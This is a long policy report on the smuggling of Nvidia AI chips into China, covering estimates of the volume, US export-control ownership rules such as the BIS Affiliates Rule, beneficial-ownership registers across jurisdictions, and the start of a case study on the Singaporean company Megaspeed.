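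People outside China rarely detect the chips themselves. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through monitoring software that operators sometimes leave open to the internet. The United States has never allowed B300 sales to China, so the chips can't be left over from earlier legal sales. But Lava could not tell exactly where they were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

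### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia used to say "there is no evidence of chip diversion", as Tom's Hardware reported. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

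By October 2026 Nvidia no longer denied that diversion happens. Responding to Lava's discovery, a spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it "a drop in the bucket" compared with the domestic computing power China already has. The spokesperson said smuggling was a "nonfactor" given the tens of millions of Nvidia processors in use in approved countries.

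Nvidia is partly right about the evidence, since defendants have admitted to only a small part of what Epoch lists. Hao Global's guilty plea covers about $50 million worth of chips that reached China. But court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged, so they cannot show that the rest is small. The comparison with China's domestic computing power is harder to defend, because ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips, 452,000 H100e, is half of the 904,000 H100e it estimates Chinese chip companies have supplied. Smuggling looks small beside the chips in use in approved countries, since Epoch's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that share is a poor measure of how much smuggled chips matter to Chinese developers.

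### Estimates for 2026

Nobody has published an estimate for 2026 as detailed as Epoch's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumed that smugglers would bring 4% of American chipmakers' planned output for the year to China, or 276,000 units, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). These units are probably B300-equivalents rather than physical chips, because 276,000 is 4% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that the Hudson Institute cites as the same think tank's forecast of American output. A B300 is worth roughly as many H100e as a B200, so this would be nearly 700,000 H100e in one year, compared with Epoch's median of 480,000 for 2025. But the 4% is an assumption in a scenario rather than a finding.

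In November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published a higher cumulative estimate, that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. It says the Commerce Department came to a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this total by each chip's power rating to get the equivalent of 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s.

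That conversion is probably too high if SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole servers, which also have processors, fans and network equipment. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch's interval. The same power would run about 860,000 B200s, at about 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, but these would equal more than 2 million H100e. SemiAnalysis did not publish the number of chips or the mix of models, so its figure is hard to compare with other estimates.

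Black-market prices are the best public evidence of how supply has changed. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States. In 2026 the price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 4 million yuan to more than 8 million ($1.1 million), according to Financial Times interviews cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that in November sellers in Shenzhen quoted The Washington Post $3 million to $3.4 million for such a server, five or six times the American price.

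Those were asking prices, and sellers may well quote a stranger more than a regular customer. Still, an increase this large suggests that smugglers could not keep up with demand in 2026. Arrests and tighter controls may have cut the supply, or Chinese developers may have wanted many more chips. If demand rose, smuggling could have grown even as prices went up, so the prices are consistent with the Institute for Progress's assumption but don't particularly support it.

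## When does ownership make a buyer restricted?

Most known smuggling schemes began with a sale to a company outside China. A seller can check such a buyer's name against every government list and find nothing, even if a restricted Chinese company owns the buyer outright. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on which ownership test applies.

| Test | What it covers | When a buyer is restricted | Status in December 2026 |
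|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The items in each entry, often everything under the EAR | BIS has listed the buyer by name | In force |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Advanced AI chips and computers that contain them | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau | In force |
| Treasury's 50% rule | Americans' dealings with sanctioned parties | Sanctioned parties own 50% or more | In force |
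| BIS Affiliates Rule | The same items as the owner's listing | Listed parties own 50% or more | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

### The name on the list and the parent's headquarters

Suppose BIS puts a Shenzhen company on the Entity List, and the company then sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in Penang. The listing covers the company's branch offices, because they are legally part of it. It does not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, a parent or a sister company, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). BIS can list the Penang company too, but its owner can then set up another.

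The Entity List doesn't stop the subsidiary from buying goods for itself. But if it acts as an agent, front or shell to get goods that its listed parent could not buy, it is probably breaking the law, as is an unrelated company that does the same. BIS encourages sellers who know they are dealing with an affiliate to make sure that the goods are not meant for the listed company.

BIS uses a broader test for advanced chips. The seller needs a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply the Penang subsidiary with an H200, whether or not BIS has listed any company in its corporate group.

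This test dates from November 2023. For a year, some companies were unsure whether it still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations and the administration then dropped that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that the test had applied all along. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, which suggests it thought some had bought them in good faith. In November 2026, BIS applied the same test to companies that rent computing power from foreign data centres (National Law Review).

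The May guidance gives no ownership percentage and does not define "ultimate parent". It is still clear how it applies to a wholly owned subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. It is less clear who the parent is when a Chinese investor holds 40% of a company and five other investors hold 12% each, or where the headquarters is when a Chinese founder moves the head office to Singapore but leaves most of the staff behind.

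### The 50% rules

The US Treasury has long used a numerical test for financial sanctions. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people and companies that Americans may not deal with and whose property they must freeze. If parties on the list together own 50% or more of another company, directly or indirectly, the Treasury treats that company as sanctioned too, even if it isn't on the list.

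BIS adopted this test for export controls on 29 September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025) applies to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List, BIS's list of military end users, or certain parts of the Treasury's list. A seller must treat such a company as if it were the listed owner.

The two rules use the same ownership threshold but differ in what they cover. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) notes that the Treasury's rule generally applies to what Americans do, while BIS's rule applies to the goods, whoever sells them. Under BIS's rule, a Taiwanese server builder would have to check who owns its Malaysian customer even if no American took part in the sale.

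### Working out the percentage

The seller adds up the stakes that restricted parties hold in a company. If they total 50% or more, the company counts as restricted, and its entire stake in the next company down is included in that company's total. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, describes this as the calculation "resetting" at each level.

If a listed firm owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C, both B and C are restricted. The listed firm's economic share of C is only 30% (60% × 50%), but the rule does not multiply the stakes. If the listed firm owns exactly half of the first company in a chain of four, and each company owns exactly half of the next, the listed firm's share of the fourth is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, but the fourth is still restricted.

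| Ownership | Listed firms' economic share | Result under the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A listed firm owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C | 30% of C | B and C are covered |
| Two listed firms own 25% each of D | 50% of D | D is covered |
| A listed firm owns 49% of E and controls it by contract | 49% of E | E is not covered, but there is a red flag |
| A listed firm owns 49% of F and 40% of G, and F owns 60% of G | About 69% of G | Probably neither is covered |

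In the last example, from the law firm Davis Polk, a listed firm owns 49% of F and 40% of G, and F owns the other 60% of G. The listed firm's economic share of G is about 69% (49% × 60% + 40%). But its stake in F is just below the threshold, so F's stake in G is ignored and only the direct 40% counts. The Treasury does not treat a company like G as sanctioned. BIS has not said explicitly that it would do the same, though Davis Polk thinks it likely. If it does, a company that is 69% owned in economic terms can fall outside the rule even though one that is 30% owned can fall under it.

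D's two owners don't have to be working together or know each other. If BIS restricts one more tightly than the other, the tighter restrictions apply to D. In BIS's example, the owners hold 35% and 15%, and the 15% owner's restrictions would apply if they were stricter.

E is the obvious weak point, because a contract could let the listed firm appoint E's directors, run its data centre and decide who uses the chips without bringing E under the rule. BIS chose ownership over control because of practical difficulties, according to Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025). Shareholdings are easier to check than private contracts. BIS does treat a "significant" minority stake, or directors shared with a listed firm, as a red flag, but the Semiconductor Industry Association complains that BIS never says how large a stake is significant.

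The rule applies only down the ownership chain, so it does not cover a listed firm's unlisted parent. It also does not cover American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed firm. It would therefore not have restricted Hao Global or Janford Realtor, the Texas and Florida companies in the smuggling cases. It might have covered their buyers abroad, but only those that were at least half owned by listed firms.

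### Red Flag 29

Sellers will often know that a listed firm owns part of a customer without knowing how much. For example, a listed firm might hold 30% of a Malaysian data-centre company, while a holding company whose owners the seller cannot identify holds another 25%. The total listed stake could then be from 30% to 55%.

Under BIS's Red Flag 29, a seller who has "knowledge" that a buyer has a listed owner must find out what percentage that owner holds. If the seller can't, it must get whatever licence a sale to the owner would need, unless an exception applies. The application must name the owner and explain what the seller did to establish its share. If BIS determines that the share is below 50%, it returns the application and says that no licence is needed.

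This makes the buyer responsible for missing information. If it can't produce its share register, it loses the sale or waits for a licence. That seems right for a data centre ordering $100 million of servers. It is harsher on a small firm buying ordinary components, because a seller may drop the customer rather than pay for the research.

Failing to check who owns the buyer is not a defence. If listed firms own 55% of the Malaysian company, an unlicensed sale to it is a violation even if the seller never found out about them. Red Flag 29, by contrast, applies only to a seller who knows about a listed owner.

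### Suspended for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025 the United States and China reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States agreed to suspend the rule, and China agreed to suspend its new export restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs adds that China promised general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

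BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025, and the rule was due to return automatically a year later. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027. On 9 November BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to the same date, which BIS had not changed again by early December.

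BIS did not consider public comments on the rule when it suspended the rule or extended the suspension. If BIS does nothing before the suspension ends, the 2025 text will return with the industry's questions unanswered. The original rule also temporarily exempted some joint ventures with American or allied companies, but that exemption was set to expire on 1 December 2025, so BIS would have to renew it. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* predicts that the rule will remain a bargaining tool and warns that it could be suspended again, revised or abruptly reinstated.

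Lawyers disagree about what sellers must do in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells clients that the duty under Red Flag 29 still applies. This seems to conflict with the suspension, which covers every change the rule made, including those to the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. Sellers still have to deal with ordinary red flags and would be unwise to ignore a listed shareholder, but an unknown ownership percentage alone does not currently seem to require a licence.

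The suspension leaves the headquarters test and the Treasury's rule in place. In December 2026 a seller still needs a licence to send an H200 to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Penang, but may not need one to send an ordinary office server.

### How many companies would the rule cover?

BIS has not published a list of the affiliates, and the available counts come mostly from businesses that sell ownership data or legal advice about the rule. WireScreen, a data company, found that roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List owned more than 20,000 Chinese companies, directly or indirectly, or about 15 each. Before BIS issued the rule, Kharon counted 3,396 parties on the whole list and found that they had thousands of majority-owned subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Almost none of these subsidiaries had ever been on a government list.

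Other estimates are vaguer. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the number of restricted parties "likely has grown well into the tens of thousands", and Sayari, another data company, also says tens of thousands. The Semiconductor Industry Association more cautiously estimates thousands of additional companies, and possibly tens of thousands. These organisations benefit from high estimates, which help them sell their services or argue against the rule. But their estimates don't differ much, and 15 affiliates for each listed party is believable when some of those parties are large state-owned groups.

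BIS estimated that the rule would produce only 245 extra licence applications a year, about one for every 80 affiliates in WireScreen's count. Many affiliates presumably buy nothing that the rule covers, and sellers would probably turn others away without applying for a licence.

### Would the rule stop diversion?

The best argument for the Affiliates Rule is that a company can set up a subsidiary much faster than BIS can list one. BIS said it had repeatedly issued new rules to add affiliates of already-listed companies, and that the owners could always create more. Kharon gives the example of Shanghai Suochen, a Chinese engineering-software company. BIS had listed the company and one direct subsidiary for developing software for the Chinese defence industry, but not several subsidiaries further down the chain that had done business with the Chinese military for years. Under the rule, the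 original listing would have covered them automatically.

The rule is much less useful against an owner willing to sell a few shares. A listed firm with 51% of a company can sell 2% to a friendly buyer and drop below the threshold. The Semiconductor Industry Association points out that a company BIS has named stays restricted until BIS removes it, while an affiliate can free itself by changing its owners. According to British company records found by Kharon, one businessman transferred a firm he owned outright to two associates, half to each, two days after BIS announced the rule. He had been transferring other firms since 2022, so the timing may be a coincidence, but the transfer shows how easy such a change is.

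BIS can still list a company by name when listed owners hold less than 50% of it, and a company that acts as a front is breaking the law whoever owns it. In both cases, BIS has to find the company and gather evidence, which is work the ownership rule was supposed to avoid. BIS also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A 25% threshold would cover a company whose listed owners cut their stake to 49%, but sellers would have to trace many more small shareholders.

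The chip industry would prefer the rule to cover only listed parties that have diverted goods through affiliates or pose a significant risk of doing so. It argues that the current version mostly affects ordinary products, which foreign competitors will supply instead. That objection is fair for basic components but weak for Nvidia's best chips, which have no full substitute. However, the headquarters test already covers most Chinese buyers of those chips.

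For advanced chips, the Affiliates Rule would mainly fill gaps. It would cover a joint venture in which listed Chinese firms own half but the ultimate parent is in Malaysia, and subsidiaries of listed companies from countries that the headquarters test leaves out. It would also extend the special restrictions on foreign-made goods for companies such as Huawei to any foreign company in which they own at least half. This matters for orders at foundries like TSMC. But the rule would have stopped Sophgo's orders only if Huawei or other listed firms had owned at least half of Sophgo.

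The hardest objection to answer is that sellers may be unable to find out who owns a customer. BIS argues that sellers should already be checking ownership for the Treasury's rule and can buy the data. The Semiconductor Industry Association replies that data companies use different sources and can disagree about who owns the same customer, and that these companies' tools are unlikely to add up the stakes of several listed owners. One seller could therefore clear a customer that another refuses. The association also warns that authorities in some countries could treat research into a customer's military links as espionage.

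## Can company registers reveal who owns a buyer?

A seller checking who owns a Malaysian customer will usually start with a company register, the official record of companies in a country or, in the United States, a state. Registers generally list the registered shareholder, the person or company that holds the shares in its own name. Anti-money-laundering law focuses more on the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. The two differ when someone owns a company through other companies, a trust or a nominee who holds the shares for them.

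### Where the trail stops

In a hypothetical case, an operating company in Penang orders $30 million worth of Nvidia servers. A Singaporean holding company owns it, and a company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI) owns the holding company. A nominee in Hong Kong holds the BVI company's shares for Mr Zhao, who lives in Hangzhou and controls an AI company there.

| Link in the chain | What an outsider can find | What stays hidden |
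|---|---|---|
| Operating company, Malaysia | Its directors; the Singaporean company as shareholder | The beneficial owner it reported |
| Holding company, Singapore | The BVI company as shareholder | The controllers it reported |
| Offshore company, BVI | Its registered agent and directors | Its shareholders and beneficial owner, unless a request succeeds |
| Nominee, Hong Kong | Nothing that connects her to the BVI company | Her agreement with Mr Zhao |
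| Mr Zhao, Hangzhou | His shares in Chinese companies | His interest in the BVI company |

The seller's search ends in the BVI. If everyone has filed truthfully, Mr Zhao's name is in government files in Malaysia, Singapore and the BVI, but the seller can't read any of them. If the nominee has posed as the owner, all three files contain her name instead, so an official who compares them will find no discrepancy.

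Even the right name would not answer the export question, because BIS wants to know where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, while these registers identify a person. Mr Zhao's entry would give his nationality and the size of his stake, but not whether his AI company controls the Penang company. A Chinese state-owned buyer may have no individual owner. In that case EU registers record the company's senior managers, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026).

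The thresholds don't match either. Most countries require companies to report only owners with about 25% or more. If three listed Chinese firms each held 20% of the Penang company, BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule would cover it because together they own 60%, but a register could correctly show no owner above the threshold. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, the EU calculates indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes in a chain (*Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*, 2024). If someone owns exactly 50% of company A, which owns exactly 50% of company B, which owns exactly 50% of company C, he has 12.5% of C and need not appear as its owner unless he controls it in some other way.

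### The global standard and the American retreat

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standard against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 24, countries must make sure their authorities can find out who owns a company. In March 2022, FATF tightened the recommendation to require that this information be adequate to identify the owner, accurate "based on verification" and up to date (FATF, 2022). Countries must also prohibit new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, and require more openness about nominees. They have to combine several ways of collecting the information, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023).

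Recommendation 24 does not require a public register, and many countries were slow to meet even its older, weaker version. In April 2022 FATF reported that 52% of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9% met its standard for effectiveness.

The United States has since abandoned most of its register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN will delete the information it has already collected about Americans. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies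 formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state must still report, and they can leave out their American owners.

Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Earthmade Computer, the American companies in the smuggling cases, would therefore be exempt. The register probably would not have exposed them even without the exemption. Alan Hsu ran Hao Global himself, and it was the end user that he hid from Lenovo.

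### Europe after the 2022 ruling

From 2018, EU law required member states to open their registers to everyone. In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this requirement because it interfered too much with owners' privacy and control over their personal data. At least eight countries immediately closed their registers to the public, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Fourteen kept them formally open, but many required users to identify themselves, pay, or download records one at a time.

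The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering package gives access to beneficial ownership registers to people with a "legitimate interest" in fighting money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. The EU's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024) presumes that journalists and civil society groups working on these subjects have such an interest. It also gives access to anyone who is likely to do business with a company and wants to keep the deal free of such crimes.

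A server seller could apply for access as a future business partner, but it would get only the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake. Journalists, civil society groups and some foreign authorities also get past owners and a description of the ownership structure, which a seller would need for the headquarters test. A seller worried only that the buyer has a Chinese parent may not qualify at all, because having one is not a crime in Europe.

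Foreign anti-money-laundering authorities can apply when they need the information for a specific case. American investigators might qualify for a smuggling case with a laundering charge, like the one against Earthmade's owner. BIS would find it much harder to use this route for a routine licence check.

Access also depends on where the company is. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer a first request within 12 working days, though they can take another 12. But in September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 member states for not declaring that they had fully adopted the access rules. Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026) found that only Austria had put new rules into operation by 25 November, and that eleven of the 18 had taken no new step. Some of these countries, including France and Luxembourg, already give limited access. Transparency International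 tested access under an earlier stage of the rules and met "rejections, delays and avoidable hurdles" (*Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*).

From July 2027 the package should make offshore owners easier to identify. A company formed outside the EU will have to register its beneficial owners in a member state before it opens a bank account there. If Mr Zhao's BVI company then opened an account in Frankfurt, his name should be in the German register.

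### The UK register and the British territories

The UK register is still free and open to everyone, including BIS. It names people with significant control, usually those with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Since November 2025, directors and these owners have had to verify their identity. Companies House, the registrar, accepts a biometric passport from any country. A year later it had verified 12.18 million appointments, or about 86% of those due, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Verification led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data.

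The checks do not yet cover limited partnerships or companies that act as owners or directors (Mondaq's *Confirmation Of Delays In IDV Rollout And Software-only Filing Of Accounts*). Companies House has also postponed until at least November 2027 checks on people who file documents for companies (Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*). Trusts are another gap. A company must report a trustee who holds more than 25% of its shares, but it reports a beneficiary only if that person can exercise significant influence or control over the trust, according to a letter from the UK Government (2026).

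The British Virgin Islands, a self-governing British territory, began giving outsiders more limited access to ownership records on 1 April 2026. Companies there must file the names of owners with 10% or more (Mondaq's *Beneficial Ownership Information In The British Virgin Islands, Including Legitimate Interest Access*), but outsiders can learn only about those with at least 25%. The Government of the Virgin Islands' *Policy on Rights of Access to the Register of Beneficial Ownership* (2025) sets a fee of $75 per request. It also requires each request to concern a specific company and be connected with money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing (paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction), so general doubts about a customer are not enough.

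The registrar then notifies the company through its agent, and the notice names the applicant if it is an organisation. The agent has five days to object and another five to file an application against disclosure, according to the BVI Financial Services Commission's *Industry Circular 11 of 2026* (2026). An investigator who uses this route therefore warns the suspect, who has time to ship the servers before the registrar decides. EU law, by contrast, requires registers to give access without alerting the company.

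Foreign governments can ask the BVI authorities directly. India did so under a tax treaty after the 2016 Panama Papers leak. A BVI official admitted in Mint's *British Virgin Islands renews India push, citing improved tax cooperation* that there had been "some challenges" in sharing the information. The British government wants its agencies to be able to search the territories' registers without asking. The minister Uma Kumaran warned in a written answer, UK Parliament's *British Virgin Islands* (2026), that hostile states could exploit the BVI's opaque companies. Sabah's *Rusya ve İran para trafiği için yeni adım!* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that London may impose direct access by law. The BVI government replies that it already shares ownership information quickly with British police.

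Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man had not opened access to their registers by late November 2026. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) found that their plans would give access to fewer kinds of applicant than EU law does.

### Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and the UAE

The registers closest to the chip trade are mostly closed to the public. In Singapore, companies must tell ACRA, the company regulator, who controls them, and send those people a notice every year to check the details (ACRA's *Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)*). Only public agencies can see the filings. Since June 2025 anyone has been able to see whether a shareholder is a nominee, but only the agencies can see who is behind the nominee, according to Allen & Gledhill's *Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2024*. A seller can still treat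 an unexplained nominee as a reason to ask questions.

Malaysia sets its threshold for beneficial ownership at 20%, according to HL Khoo Group's *What Is the Beneficial Ownership in Malaysia?* SSM, the Malaysian registrar, approves new ownership filings automatically and reviews only corrections. Banks and Malaysian enforcement agencies can consult the register (NewPages' *Criteria of Beneficial Ownership*), but a foreign server company can't.

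Hong Kong has no central register of beneficial owners. Since 2018 each company has had to keep its own list of significant controllers and show it to law-enforcement officers on demand. Anyone can buy a company's annual return, but it names only the registered shareholders. Under a 2023 cabinet decision, the United Arab Emirates requires companies to report their beneficial owners to their licensing authority, and keeps the reports confidential. Its two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own rules.

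| Place | Ownership threshold | Verification | Public access | Access for foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25%, for some foreign-formed companies only | None by FinCEN on filing | None | Through a US federal agency |
| EU | 25% | Registrar's checks; banks report errors | Legitimate interest | Anti-money-laundering authorities, case by case |
| UK | More than 25% | Identity checks on individuals | Full | Same as the public |
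| Singapore | More than 25% | Yearly notices; checks by the regulator | Nominee status only | By request to a Singaporean agency |
| Malaysia | 20% | Automatic approval of new filings | None | By request to a Malaysian agency |
| Hong Kong | More than 25% | The company's own inquiries | None | By request to Hong Kong police or regulators |
| BVI | 10% to file, 25% to disclose | Agents check identity documents | Legitimate interest; company notified | By request to BVI authorities |
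| UAE | 25% | Licensing authority may inspect | None | By request to UAE authorities |

Most of these countries also apply a separate test for people who control a company without owning much of it. Where access is "by request", BIS needs another government to agree, and a request about American chip controls may not be a priority in Hong Kong.

### What foreigners can see in Chinese records

The Chinese government runs a free website, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, that lists a company's legal representative, its registered capital and, for most limited companies, its shareholders. Private services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha link these records, so users can trace shareholdings through several levels. For the headquarters test, these linked records can be more useful than a European register, because they show the chain of companies and often lead to a state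 body.

Foreigners have found these records harder to access since about 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Qichacha and Tianyancha no longer worked outside mainland China, and that the data company Wind had stopped giving some foreign clients company registration records. The government website often fails to load from abroad. In March 2023 the authorities detained five local employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies for clients, and in July a broader counter-espionage law took effect. The chip industry's warning that ownership research could count as spying is therefore plausible.

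Foreigners can still get some of this information from researchers inside China, data companies and older copies of the records. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement records as recently as January 2026.

Public company registers do not show the beneficial owners that Chinese companies report. China began collecting this information in November 2024, with a 25% threshold, and gave existing companies a year to file. Government agencies can use it, and banks can consult it when checking customers. Shareholder records can also mislead when control depends on contracts. For example, many large Chinese internet groups run licensed businesses through companies whose registered shareholders are a few Chinese individuals, while a parent in the Cayman Islands controls those companies by contract.

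None of this would expose Mr Zhao's link to Penang. Chinese records could show that he controls the AI company in Hangzhou, but an investigator would first have to learn his name from somewhere else.

### How accurate are the registers?

Verifying a person's identity is much easier than verifying what they own. The nominee in Hong Kong is a real person with a valid passport, so she would pass the British check. Belgium goes further and requires companies to upload evidence for each owner, such as an extract from the share register (ALTIUS, *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?*, 2026). But the BVI company's share register would list the nominee as the shareholder.

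Researchers have tested registers mainly by looking for missing or impossible entries. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 335,000 companies in the UK register that declared no beneficial owner. This can be lawful if nobody holds more than 25%, so the count does not measure dishonesty. openDemocracy's *Never mind the Pandora Papers* later counted about 3,000 UK companies and partnerships that had not yet identified their owners, and 700 that had identified an owner but lacked the person's details. These are less than 0.1% of some 5 million active companies, but the low share is not very reassuring because a smuggler needs only one company. The article cites Seabon, an anonymous British shell company that handled $9 billion moved out of Russia.

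*Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) found much larger gaps in another British register, where foreign companies that own property in the UK have had to name their beneficial owners since 2022. The study matched this register to land records covering about 152,000 properties. For 71% of them, information about the owners was missing or not public, most often because a trust was involved. Most of these companies had obeyed the law, which let them keep the people behind a trust out of public view.

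*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes the best-known experiment on firms that set up companies. The researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. The experiment is more than a decade old and predates most of the present rules, but it shows why it is risky to rely on these firms to check owners.

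Some evidence suggests that disclosure changes what owners do. In 2020, a year after Luxembourg created a public register of owners, more companies deregistered there than registered for the first time on record, according to Transparency International EU's December brief. Companies may have left to avoid publicity, but there was no comparison group and the pandemic began that year. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2023) made a more careful comparison in *The End of Londongrad?* and found that purchases of British property by companies in tax havens fell after the disclosure law. Neither result shows whether the owners gave up hiding or found another way to do it.

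Penalties have been a weak deterrent so far. British courts have convicted 131 defendants of failing to file annual statements in cases where an unverified identity made the offence worse. The fines totalled £32,745, or about £250 per defendant, which is less than a thousandth of the price of an eight-chip AI server.

### What commercial databases add

Data companies such as Kharon, Sayari and WireScreen combine registers from many countries, translate them, keep old versions and compare the names with government lists. This can reveal links that no national register contains. For the invented buyer, a database might show that the Penang company's director once worked for Mr Zhao's AI company, or that the two companies shared a telephone number. Either link would give the seller reason to ask questions, but would not prove ownership.

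Company databases cannot copy registers that are closed to the public, and they repeat the errors in those that are open. Their coverage is also uneven. A 2020 OECD study by Bajgar and colleagues found that firms in Orbis, one of the largest databases, were on average larger and older than firms in general, so it may miss a small company formed 20 days ago to buy chips.

European law lets data companies use the registers for anti-money-laundering products, but they can supply those products only to authorities and to businesses legally required to check for money laundering, such as banks. A server builder normally has no such duty, so its compliance staff could not buy information about who owns a Dutch customer, even though its bank could have that information.

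### Privacy and cost

The privacy objection is strongest against registers that anyone can browse. In the case that led to the 2022 ruling, an owner argued that publicity could expose him to kidnapping. Transparency International EU replies that registers disclose neither a person's net worth nor a company's assets, and that owners can usually give a work address. It also claims that there is no evidence that disclosure causes harm. This reply underrates the risk to owners in countries where kidnapping is common, because a criminal can guess at someone's wealth from a 60% stake in a well-known company. The new EU rules exempt owners who face a disproportionate risk (the European Union's *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers* (2024)). Export enforcement doesn't need fully public registers, as long as customs and export authorities can search them without alerting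 the company.

The American government retreated mainly because of cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the reporting requirement a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". In 2022, FinCEN had estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report, but that all companies together would spend about $22.7 billion in the first year. That is a lot if the aim is to catch a few shell companies. The UK, however, estimates that a fully verified register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year for corporate transparency alone.

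Bessent said the exemption does not compromise national security. *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that ownership data has become a security tool, useful against evasion of controls on goods with military uses. It points out that China's foreign-exchange authority acquired European energy and telecoms assets through seven British Virgin Islands companies that controlled 28 holding companies in Luxembourg.

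For advanced chips, a narrower duty would avoid most of the cost. Few companies order $30 million worth of servers, and those that do can afford to produce certified share registers for every company above them in the ownership chain, plus a signed statement that nobody holds shares as a nominee. An honest buyer could supply these documents within days. Mr Zhao's nominee could sign a false statement, but the seller would then have a document that prosecutors could use against the nominee.

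## What happened in the Megaspeed case?

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. It had no revenue in 2023, but by December 2025 it had become the region's biggest buyer of Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). American investigators suspect that it diverted some of the chips to China. No charges against the company have been reported, and it denies wrongdoing. Two governments, Nvidia, journalists and researchers have tried to establish who controlled Megaspeed and where its chips were, but neither question is settled.

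### The owners on paper

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video-game developer. It registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In March 2023, five months after the first American chip controls, it changed its name to Megaspeed and all its shares passed to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became Megaspeed's managing director that month.

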